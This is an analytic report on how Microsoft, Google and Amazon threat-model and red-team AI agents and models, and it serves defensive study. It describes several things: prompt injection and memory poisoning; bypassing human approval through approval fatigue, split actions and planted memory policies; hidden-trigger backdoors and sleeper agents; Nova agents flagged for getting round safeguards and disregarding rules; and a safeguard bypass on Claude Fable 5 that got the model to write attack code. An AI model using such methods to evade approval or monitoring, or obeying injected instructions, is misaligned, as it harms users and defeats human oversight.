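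Memory needs its own controls. Microsoft's *Manage agentic memory safety* advises checking that the user intended something to be stored, refusing to store passwords or payment details, and labelling each memory with its source and date. Ordinary access controls should keep one user's memories from another, because instructing the model to do so is not reliable. The software should also recheck each memory when the agent retrieves it, in case it is out of date or someone has tampered with it. In its Microsoft 365 assistant, Microsoft scans content for injected instructions before storing it, checks that a memory update matches what the user asked for, and records the update in an audit log.

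A tester who starts a new conversation for every attempt will miss delayed attacks, such as an instruction that takes effect a week later. Microsoft therefore recommends tests that run across several sessions.

The last step is to plan for detection and response. The team decides which problems the software can handle by itself, for example by slowing down requests or revoking access, and which need a person. The team then revisits the threat model as the product and the attacks change.

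Microsoft also offers the method to other organisations through its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists drawbacks, including a more complicated design, slower responses and more work for the people who review logs and approvals. An email agent that asks permission for every message may not save its user much time.

### The taxonomy of failures in agents

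The method gives a team questions, but the team must come up with the answers itself. To help with this, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a catalogue of failures in April 2025. According to *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the red team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. It applied the technique to existing agents and to ones it expected people to build.

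Microsoft's team started with failures it had found in the company's own agents, then had other groups in the company review the list, and interviewed outside developers. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) divides the results into security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures, which harm users or society. Some failures are unique to agents, such as those in communication between agents. Others, including bias and invented facts, also occurred in earlier systems but matter more when an agent acts on them. The safety failures include serving some users worse than others, which partly answers Shostack's complaint about the 2019 list.

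In June 2026 the team added seven categories, partly because of rapid growth in the tools that agents use. Many agents now connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. In 2025, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. The table applies the new categories to agents like the one above.

| New category | What could happen |
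|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside tool comes with hidden instructions in its description |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the user's task redirect the agent to the attacker's aim |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have, and another agent believes it |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An agent that operates a screen follows text too small for a person to notice |
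| Session context contamination | Something the agent read early in a long session biases its later decisions |
| MCP and plug-in abuse | A malicious tool server changes how the agent uses a trusted one |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, or the rules for when it must ask for approval |

Over the year of testing, the failure that the red team exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval, one of the standard defences. Sometimes people had received so many approval requests that they stopped reading them. In other cases the testers split an action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. Several attacks began with outside content and needed no human action after someone had started the agent. A separate summary by Microsoft adds that a policy planted in an agent's memory could get round the approval prompt, and that the team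 had seen attackers reach memory mainly through email.

An approval button in an email agent is useful only if the user can tell what they are approving. Microsoft advises developers to generate the description of each action from the actual tool call, since a compromised agent could misdescribe what it is doing. Developers should also show the parts of a combined action separately and require stricter approval for anything the user can't undo.

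In its announcement, the red team describes these results with phrases such as "very high frequency" but doesn't give the number of systems tested or attempts made. Readers can't tell whether most of the agents had the weakness or a few had it badly. The team also reports that the year's findings disproved some of its predictions from 2025, but doesn't identify them. Those predictions would show where its original threat model was wrong. Even so, the revision improves on the 2019 taxonomy, which relied mostly on academic experiments, because the team made it after attacking systems that people were using.

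One of the new categories is hard to reconcile with the bug bar, which puts extraction of the system prompt out of scope. The red team now argues that a leaked prompt is mostly an embarrassment for a simple chatbot but can be much more serious for an agent. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the system worked, which testers could often do just by asking. The two positions are compatible if the bug bar is meant to rate the damage from a single flaw. However, an outside researcher who finds only the first step of such an attack may have little reason to report it.

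### Tampered models

The 2019 guide told engineers to assume that an attacker had compromised their training data supplier. Many companies now get a complete model from someone else, and cloud providers offer customers other developers' models alongside their own. A model's supplier therefore deserves at least as much suspicion, especially if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download, alter and redistribute its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

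An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger makes it do something harmful. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that Anthropic had tried several kinds of safety training on such models without removing the hidden behaviour. Ordinary red teaming is unlikely to reveal this behaviour, because testers who don't know the trigger will almost always see the model work properly.

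In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a paper by Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA on the risks of open-weight models. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the paper sorts these risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. The paper's main advice on tampering is to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because no amount of testing can prove that a file is the one its developer released, whereas a cryptographic signature can. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. If a model has no signature, the two companies recommend recording its integrity as an unresolved risk.

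A signature only proves that nobody has changed the file since its publisher signed it. If the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will be valid and the model will still be dangerous. Compressing a model or training it further can also weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance, so someone who tests only performance could easily miss the change.

Two Microsoft posts from November 2026 concern agents. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) showed that altering fewer than ten of a model's neurons could give a capable agent hidden behaviour. It also found that the most advanced AI agents could detect such changes by inspecting the weights. This is encouraging, but the changes were small, and the method may work less well on hidden behaviour acquired through training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues,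 2026) covers that kind of behaviour, and describes how poisoned datasets and saved copies of models could cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery have shown that planting a hidden trigger in a model takes modest resources. They used a public dataset and a rented processor to give a small open model a trigger that made it hand over a project's credentials when it ran inside a coding tool. Markovic reports that they thought almost nothing companies currently use would detect this.

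Older kinds of supply-chain attack still work. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of Microsoft's software for building agents contained malware. The releases were on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. The malware stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for two services that developers use to build software. The attacker did not need to touch a model. Marshall and colleagues had warned in 2019 that breaking the underlying software was easier. A red team that tested only an agent's responses could have missed this attack too.

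### Whether engineers have adopted the method

Microsoft has added threat modelling for agents to the SDL and its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI. It taught the techniques to more than 3,000 engineers in workshops, according to the Transparency Report. This is better evidence of adoption than anything Microsoft published with the 2019 guidance.

We still can't infer much about the products from attendance. An engineer can attend a workshop and never draw a diagram, or draw one and lose the argument over delaying a release. We also don't know what share of the people building agents attended. If the workshops attracted mainly engineers who already cared about security, the teams most in need of help may have stayed away.

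To show that the method reduces flaws, Microsoft would have to compare similar agents built with and without it, as Lipner and Howard compared software built before and after the original SDL. Counting flaws over time would not be enough, because the number of known flaws could rise even if the threat modelling was working. Agents are gaining tools and memory, which creates more to attack, and better logging will reveal problems that used to go unnoticed.

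In its threat-modelling guidance, Microsoft advises other organisations to check whether their teams paired the risks they identified with mitigations, and whether they discovered misuse from their own logs or from users' complaints. For agents' memory, it suggests tracking the percentage of known threats that detection rules cover and the time it takes to find and repair a corrupted memory. The same figures for Microsoft's own agents would be better evidence of their security than the number of engineers involved.

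## What Microsoft's records show about scope and coverage

Microsoft has published an account of how its AI Red Team works and yearly counts of the team's operations. We can use these to roughly estimate how much of the company's output the team tests, but we learn very little about what it finds.

### How the team describes a flaw

The team breaks each attack or failure into five parts, which it calls its ontology. The table applies them to an example from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, in which a scammer attacks an assistant that summarises email.

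| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps to reproduce it | An indirect prompt injection hidden in an email |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell its instructions from the user's data |
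| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks a malicious link and loses data or installs malware |

Where possible, the team matches tactics and techniques to entries in ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS. A single attack may exploit several weaknesses and cause several kinds of harm, and one weakness may need more than one fix. Two people could therefore count the weaknesses found in the same operation differently.

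Microsoft's red team also simulates users who aren't hostile. Its members have posed as people in distress, such as someone who has lost a loved one, to see whether a chatbot's replies could make things worse. The team thinks it is probably worse for an ordinary user to come across harmful content by accident than for someone to get the same content by evading the safeguards.

Testers start planning with impact, although it comes last in the table. They ask what harm a product could do, given its abilities and where people will use it, then work backwards to how that harm might come about. A team that started from its favourite attacks could produce impressive failures with little effect on anyone. The setting matters because the same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake is far more serious. Considering a model's abilities also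 saves time. Large models can often follow instructions in encoded text that small models don't understand, so there is little point in trying encoded text on a small model.

The red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. This division makes sense because the engineers who built a product know what a change might break, and the testers don't have to judge their own repairs. But it leaves the decision on what to fix with people who have a launch date to meet. When an outsider reports a flaw, the Microsoft Security Response Center verifies the fix, if possible with the person who reported it. In its G7 report, Microsoft describes no such check for flaws found internally. The red team does sometimes retest after a repair. Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models, went through several rounds of attack and repair before release.

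### Operations since 2021

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran over 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were applications and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins (add-ons that connect an assistant to other software) and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three-quarters were therefore systems built around a model rather than models alone. This balance seems sensible, because two applications that use the same model can have very different weaknesses. The breakdown has no category for platform services, although Microsoft says it red-teams those too.

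In 2021 Microsoft's AI red team concentrated on conventional application security. Since then it has increasingly tested for responsible AI harms, which it saw more often as the company put language models into more products. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, the team's founder, Siva Kumar, recalls that its tools, taxonomy and procedures stopped working when it got early access to GPT-4 in 2022. The team had to rethink who an attacker might be, because anyone who could type could now try to misuse a model. It now includes specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology as well as security engineers, and it still looks for ways to steal data, obtain credentials or run an attacker's code.

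This shift makes the team's results harder to count. Testers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, they may not know why it worked or how often it would work again, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) reports 67 operations for 2024. If the team spread them evenly over the year, it did about 56 by the end of October, which leaves about 25 of the first 80 for the previous three years. The product mix would then mostly reflect 2024, unless Microsoft counted operations differently in the two documents. In 2024 the team also tested several kinds of product for the first time, including models that turn text into video or audio.

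In 2025 the team carried out more than 100 operations, which Microsoft describes as 1.5 times as much testing as the year before. Automation may have helped, since the team makes heavy use of PyRIT, an open-source tool it built to generate variations of an attack and score the responses. But a week of work on a plugin and months of work on a new model each count as one operation, so we can't tell whether the average product got more scrutiny or less.

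### Which products reach the team

The AI Red Team tests high-risk products, and developers test the rest themselves. The team has tested every Phi release, every flagship copilot and every flagship model in the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models. As a rougher guide, Siva Kumar says that if an executive has talked about a copilot on stage, the team has probably tested it. A product's prominence indicates how many people a failure might affect, but it is a weaker guide to how severe the harm would be, since an obscure hospital tool could harm each patient more than a popular writing assistant harms each user.

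Red-team operations are part of a wider review before release. A product team submits a case and answers a few factual questions, and Microsoft's software uses the answers to assign requirements that fit the level of risk. Specialists in responsible AI also advise the team. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 of these cases for generative AI, about 30% of which involved agents. Assigning requirements automatically makes this volume manageable, but a wrong answer could give a risky product lighter requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to make sure assessments fit the product.

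Some products also need a Sensitive Use review because their foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include software that prioritises access to healthcare and camera systems that could restrict people's right to assemble in public. The company has handled over 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026. Of those, more than 30% involved agents or similar features and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Reviewers often impose requirements beyond the company's normal rules.

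A Sensitive Use review can include extensive red teaming. Before Microsoft added voice conversations to its consumer Copilot in October 2024, internal and external teams attacked both the underlying OpenAI model and the finished application, with and without extra safeguards, which helps show how much the safeguards contribute. The product team used the findings to design further measurements. It also added a mechanism that blocks speech too different from the available voices, so Copilot would not imitate real people.

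### Estimating the team's coverage

Microsoft's counts allow a rough estimate of the share of releases that the red team tests. Up to October 2024, 80 operations covered 100 products, or about 1.25 products per operation. The table applies that ratio to later counts.

| | 2024 | Most recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team operations | 67 | More than 100, in 2025 |
| Products tested, at 1.25 per operation | About 84 | About 125 |
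| Generative AI cases reviewed | More than 1,300, in 2024 | Nearly 2,500, from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Estimated share tested | About 6% | About 5% |

The 2024 estimate is more reliable because both counts cover the same year, while the more recent counts overlap by only six months. We also can't conclude that coverage fell from 6% to 5%, because the review figures are 18 months apart and the operation figures only 12.

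The team reached a small share of 2,500 cases whether each operation in 2025 covered one product (about 4%) or two (about 8%).

A bigger problem is that the 5% is a share of cases, not products. A case can be a new application, a new feature, a switch to a newer model or support for another language. If many cases are small changes to products that the team has already tested, the share of products tested is higher than 5%. When Microsoft tests a widely used model, it also learns something about every application built on that model, though not about the weaknesses that each application adds.

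The team also chooses its targets by risk, so 5% of cases could account for a much larger share of the possible harm. Even so, there may be more high-risk products than the team can test. If all 125 products had been Sensitive Use cases, the team would have tested about 28% of the 450. This suggests that most sensitive uses go ahead without a red-team operation of their own. It isn't evidence of neglect, because Microsoft may classify products as high risk for other reasons, and some sensitive uses may give an attacker little to exploit.

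The remaining 95% of cases may still be tested, because developers red-team their own products with tools and guidance from the central team. Microsoft's counts of operations cover only the central team. If the estimate is even roughly right, developers do most of the company's red teaming before release, and we know very little about that work.

### Copilot Cowork's review

Copilot Cowork is an agent within Microsoft 365 Copilot that can send emails with attachments, schedule meetings and manage a user's calendar. These abilities qualified it for a Sensitive Use review. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks: jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content, and a lack of accuracy or robustness.

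Cowork's developers then ran their own evaluations of how well it resisted attacks, avoided harmful output, and kept to its task and the relevant material. Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" while maintaining performance, but doesn't say whether the comparison was with an earlier build, another product or something else. It also gives no figures, so customers can't tell how often injected instructions succeeded.

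Microsoft has been more specific about other products. When it tested a Phi-4 model that accepts speech, the model inferred sensitive attributes, such as a speaker's country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. A standing instruction not to make such inferences reduced the rate to 0.4%.

Microsoft's published account also doesn't establish whether the red team attacked Cowork itself in a full operation. Microsoft credits the team with helping to identify the risks, and the developers with the evaluations.

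The developers added several protections to Cowork. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It treats outside data with caution, warns the user about suspected prompt injections, and can access only what the user can already access.

The exception for advance permission may be a weak point, since the red team succeeded most consistently against agents by bypassing human approval. A user who tells Cowork to answer the morning's email may be approving messages before Cowork writes them. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions helps too, but a hijacked agent could still misuse anything the user can read.

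Microsoft released Cowork through its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The first stage limited how many people were exposed to any problems while the developers collected feedback. Microsoft explains the purpose of this stage but not what the developers learned from it.

### Red teaming of frontier models

Microsoft has a separate process for its most capable models, which could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds two capabilities to the three the company already tracked (weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy). One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The other is harmful manipulation, a model's ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

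The February 2026 version also discloses more about how Microsoft plans its red teaming. For each capability, the company draws up risk models with advice from outside experts. The risk models describe who might misuse an AI model, how they might do it, how much harm could follow, and which technical obstacles they would face.

The obstacles determine what Microsoft tests first. If a model lacks a skill that an attack requires, assessors can rule out that scenario early. They screen models with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. They do this during and after initial training, after later training, and before deployment, and repeat it at least every six months. They use only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because they can't identify the most capable models with a test that every model passes.

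A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, in which red teamers work through the most important scenarios. They try to get the model to do as much as it can, for example by training it further, giving it tools or setting up several agents to work together. An attacker with enough resources could do the same, so testing only the unmodified model could underestimate the danger. Assessors also consider how much the model adds to the tools and information that people already have. This comparison supplies the baseline that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found missing from most red-teaming reports.

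Microsoft's experts, who must be independent of the model's developers, involve outsiders when they think it appropriate. The outsiders sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's tests. Review is a weaker check, because reviewers can't discover failures that Microsoft didn't test for.

If Microsoft rates a model high risk, red teams also simulate attempts to steal its weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards Microsoft applies to its hosted version.

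Senior executives make the final decision on release. Microsoft has committed to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. This commitment is hard to apply to the two new capabilities because the company is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept, and hasn't set the low-to-critical thresholds it uses for the other three.

Microsoft says the revision made its practices more transparent without changing its operational policy, so the red-teaming steps presumably describe what the company was already doing. We would need to see the assessments of particular models to know how thoroughly it carries out those steps.

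### Other developers' models on Azure

The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it substantially, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. It would normally not cover a model that Microsoft hosts unchanged.

Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud can choose from many such models in a catalogue called Foundry. Microsoft advertises more than 11,000, although one of its documentation pages gives the number as more than 1,900. On either figure, the red team could not test them all at its present rate of about 100 operations a year.

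How much testing a model gets depends partly on who sells it. Microsoft says the models it sells directly "undergo rigorous evaluation" and follow its responsible AI standards. In 2025 it described models from partners and the community as the vast majority of its catalogue. Microsoft warns in its transparency note on safety evaluations that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". These include Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whoever sells the model.

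Microsoft runs security scans on some hosted models and shows on each model's information page whether it has been scanned, but acknowledges that no scan can detect everything malicious. It tests especially prominent models more thoroughly. Before it offered DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, experts examined the source code and red teams attacked the system. Customers who pick an obscure model should assume that Microsoft has not done this for it.

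The clearest public example of red teaming affecting a release involves xAI's model Grok 4. Çıtak (2025) writes in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* that Microsoft planned to offer the model only to selected customers, rather than launch it fully, after red teamers reported "ugly" safety findings. Tom's Hardware reports in *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* that Microsoft later made it available to all its customers. In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft describes a month of work with xAI that included a suite of safety tests.

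If Çıtak's account is right, the testers' findings limited who could use the model while the two companies worked on it, which is what testing before release should do. We don't know how serious the findings were or how many of the problems remained when the restriction ended.

### Results that Microsoft does not publish

The Grok 4 delay became public through the press. In its annual reports, Microsoft doesn't disclose how many launches red teaming has delayed or stopped. It also doesn't break down the red team's findings by severity or report what share product teams fixed before launch.

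The increase from 67 operations to more than 100 shows that Microsoft did more red teaming, but we can't judge the results without figures on how severe the flaws were and how product teams handled them. The additional operations might have uncovered dozens of critical flaws or mostly minor ones. A product team might have fixed a serious flaw, accepted it as a known risk or postponed the fix until after release.

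Microsoft probably already has much of this information. It says its internal software helps managers track test results and risk trends, and it publishes a breakdown, by impact, of the AI cases that outsiders report.

Microsoft could publish the share of critical security findings that product teams fixed before launch. Customers could then see whether product teams act on the red team's most serious warnings, and attackers could do little with the percentage. There are good reasons to be more cautious about publishing other results. Details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, a high total number of findings could mean either weak products or good testers, and responsible AI harms are harder to rate consistently than security flaws.

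## What Google and Amazon disclose about their testing

Google has explained how its AI Red Team works, but not how many operations the team carries out or what it finds. Amazon has published detailed results for its Nova models. Most concern whether a model could help someone build a weapon or hack a computer, so customers can learn little from them about whether someone could hack the service itself.

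### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 to apply its software security practices, such as testing and control of suppliers, to AI. Under the framework's six elements, an organisation should extend its existing security to AI, watch for attacks on AI as it does for other attacks, automate its defences, use consistent controls across its platforms, adjust those controls quickly as it learns, and consider an AI system's risks within the business process it serves.

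SAIF's six elements are aims, and they don't specify when someone must test a product or who can stop its release. Microsoft's SDL, by contrast, requires a team to get approval at fixed points.

A month later, Fabian and Crisp explained how red teaming supports the framework. They wanted the engineers who build an AI product to do adequate adversarial testing themselves, with the red team's simulated attacks as a supplement. Microsoft divides the work similarly, but Fabian and Crisp give no rule like Microsoft's for which products the central team must attack.

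### Six kinds of attack

Fabian and Crisp listed the six kinds of attack on AI that they considered most realistic. The table shows which part of a hosted product each one would test.

| Attack | Part of the product it tests | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | How the application combines its instructions with outside text | A student gets a grammar checker to mark a wrong sentence as correct |
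| Training-data extraction | What the model can repeat from its training data | An autocomplete feature trained on private email reveals that a man is looking for a new job |
| Backdoor | The stored model, and who can alter or replace it | A student retrains an essay grader to reward a particular word |
| Adversarial example | How the model interprets images, sound or other input | An altered photo gets past a social network's filter for unsafe pictures |
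| Data poisoning | The supply of training data | Someone buys expired websites about a politician and fills them with praise |
| Exfiltration | The interface that customers query, and the internal network that holds the model | A competitor collects a model's answers and trains a copy on them |

The examples are invented, but published research supports some of them. In one experiment that Fabian and Crisp cite, researchers got a language model to reproduce several people's names, addresses and phone numbers, although the details had appeared only once in its training data. Other research suggested that an attacker could poison a model by controlling 0.01% of its dataset, much less than the 8% in the warfarin experiment, though the attackers had different aims.

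The attacks differ in the access they need. A paying customer could try a prompt attack or copy a model through its answers. An attacker would normally have to work for the provider or break into its network to put a backdoor in a hosted model or steal the model file. An outside researcher can't legitimately get that access, so customers depend on the provider to test its defenses against these two attacks.

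The same attack can also be trivial in one product and serious in another. Fabian and Crisp describe someone who alters a selfie so that a website mistakes them for a celebrity, which harms almost nobody. A similar trick against an image safety filter could expose many people to unsafe images.

Fabian and Crisp say that Google's red team exercises had revealed potential vulnerabilities and helped the company anticipate attacks that later appeared. Because they don't describe a flaw in any named Google product, their report is weak evidence of what Google found, though it is good evidence of what Google was looking for in 2023.

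### How Google's red team works now

*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the team's methods more fully. The team starts an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It then works out what the attacker would target and the steps required. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a criminal who can send messages to an employee and wants a confidential contract.

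To keep these scenarios realistic, the team uses intelligence from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and from the company's Threat Intelligence Group. It also draws on research from Google DeepMind and on the work of colleagues who test for abusive content. But Fabian and Rosenblatt acknowledge that real attacks on AI have so far been rare. The team can probably learn more from threat intelligence about how criminals enter a network than about how they would manipulate a model once inside, so it also has to judge which attacks from academic research would work on a real product.

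The team has found that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can take actions or read sensitive information. This is a strong reason to red-team finished products, especially agents that can unlock a front door or read business documents.

Google's AI specialists often work with its conventional red team. The conventional team might break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can tamper with a model there. These exercises test both whether an attacker could reach the model and what they could do to it.

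The rules of engagement limit the team to systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. This seems to exclude applications that customers build on Google's cloud, even those that use a Google model. The testers may not bribe or threaten anyone, and they attack synthetic accounts so that they never touch real customers' data.

Google's red team also keeps a detailed log, which helps defenders tell the team from a real intruder during an exercise. Afterwards, the two sides review which attacks the defenders detected and which they missed. Microsoft's accounts of its AI Red Team focus more on product flaws, while Google also uses red teaming to train and test the people who would respond to an attack.

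The red team then writes up each attack as a narrative and gives it to the relevant teams. A narrative can show how several minor weaknesses combined into a serious one, which would be easy to miss in a list of separate bugs. Google doesn't disclose who decides whether to fix a problem, how long they have, or whether an unfixed problem can delay a launch. Fabian and Crisp recommended in 2023 that testers try new techniques on products they had already tested.

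Google's team says it keeps its methods up to date, but Fabian and Rosenblatt name the same six types of attack as the 2023 report. Microsoft has added categories specifically for agents. Google's team may still test for many of the same failures, since its broad category of prompt attacks could cover them. Google has also published tests of its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection.

### Amazon's evaluations of Nova

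Amazon tests its Nova models under its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published in connection with the Paris AI summit of 2025. The framework sets a critical threshold in each of three areas:

- **Weapons:** the model gives a non-expert enough extra help to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** it enables a non-expert to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities beyond what existing tools and research allow.
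- **Automated AI research:** it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards or pause its release.

Amazon published its first evaluation in July 2025, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). A second followed in January 2026, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). Both combined automated benchmarks with work by human experts. The table gives the main benchmark scores, with the older Nova Pro for comparison.

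| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure, multiple choice | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Finding and correcting laboratory mistakes, written answers | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
| Solving virology laboratory problems | 15% | 30% | 29% |
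| Hacking challenges, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hacking challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The newer models improved more at practical laboratory problems than at recalling facts about biology. Both also beat the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on the virology test with internet access. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than making a weapon, so Amazon also needed evidence from people.

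For Nova Premier, the outside firm Nemesys Insights chose 120 prompts about biology, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% false-negative rate, which implies that the experts had put about 72 prompts in that category.

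The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold. Amazon judged the model safe to release.

The model could answer most of the forbidden questions and still pass because the threshold depends on whether a non-expert could go on to produce and deploy a weapon, and accurate but incomplete answers may not be enough for that. But the result suggests that refusals were a weak safeguard for this model, so Amazon would need better protection if a later model gave more complete answers.

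For Nova 2.0 Lite, Nemesys ran a much larger study with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model stayed below the overall threshold for weapons but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. Krishna and colleagues don't report how large the improvement was, how Nemesys divided the participants, or whether anyone repeated the study with the new filters.

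This is one of the clearest published cases of a cloud provider changing its safeguards because of a test. Amazon published the model on 2 December 2025, according to AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), eight weeks before the evaluation came out. Amazon's framework requires testing before deployment, and companies often publish results later. But the evaluation gives no dates for the radiological finding or the new filters, so we can't tell whether customers used the model without those filters.

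### Hacking and research tests

The hacking scores come from 40 challenges in which a model must break into a practice system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Without guidance, Nova Premier solved one, the same as Nova Pro, and Nova 2.0 Lite solved four. With guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite's score doubled, a gain of 7.5 percentage points that Amazon describes as 7.5%. Most of the gain was on easy challenges.

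Amazon's security staff also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that evades detection and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software. They tested Nova 2.0 Lite on practice networks, first on its own, then with extra information, and finally as a human tester's assistant. They judged that neither model crossed the threshold.

Safeguards make the Nova Premier results harder to interpret. In one challenge, the model planned an attack correctly, but a content filter blocked it from finishing. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacked the skill or that a filter stopped it, but only a lack of skill would still limit someone who bypassed the filter. For this reason, Microsoft commits to drawing out as much capability as it can from its most capable models.

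METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, raised a similar concern about Amazon's tests of automated research and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. It also thought better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change its conclusion that Nova Premier could not automate AI research.

As part of the research tests, Amazon had copies of each model work together or compete in 100 simulated scenarios. AI judges looked for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get round safeguards and disregard for rules. They flagged 56% of Nova Premier's scenarios, compared with 33% of Nova Pro's. Reviewers found that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. The flagged behaviour still matters to a business that wants to run agents on Nova Premier, because an agent can do a lot of damage to one company without automating AI research.

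### Dangerous help and breaches of the service

Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on uplift, the difference a model makes to what someone could do anyway. In its simplest form,

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with other available tools.

Testers don't need this comparison to find out whether someone can breach a service. If one customer can read another's email, the provider has a serious flaw even if every competitor has the same one.

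If a company builds the email assistant on Nova 2.0 Lite, a user who asks it for help with a weapon is an authorised customer, and the request crosses no trust boundary. The possible victims are people outside the service, whereas an indirect prompt injection would harm the user. Either risk can exist without the other, since a model with no knowledge of weapons could still follow injected instructions, and a perfectly secure service could host a model that gives expert advice on nerve agents.

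The fixes differ too. Amazon can filter answers about radiological weapons, but that does nothing to stop an injected instruction about invoices.

In the cyberattack tests, Amazon's staff tested whether Nova could break into other computers. The results don't show whether an outsider could take control of Nova. This limit matters for Nova Act, Amazon's service for agents that operate user interfaces, which runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues say their evaluation is also indicative of that custom model. That is reasonable for the model's knowledge and skills, but an agent that uses websites may come across hostile pages that the capability tests didn't include.

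Amazon also tests for other problems. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds* (Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues) describes security and safety testing of Nova with the firm Chatterbox Labs, and Amazon pays outsiders who report flaws through a bug bounty. But its two frontier-risk evaluations give no success rate for indirect prompt injection and no count of security flaws in the hosted service.

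### Other companies' models on Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out models from many developers through its Bedrock service. Amazon's safety framework covers the models Amazon develops, not those from other developers. AWS does not appear to have published a standard test that every outside model must pass, and the best public evidence of its checks concerns one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

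Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Bedrock was offering it that day (Yun, 2026). Amazon researchers then reported a way round its safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon took the report to US officials on 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone.

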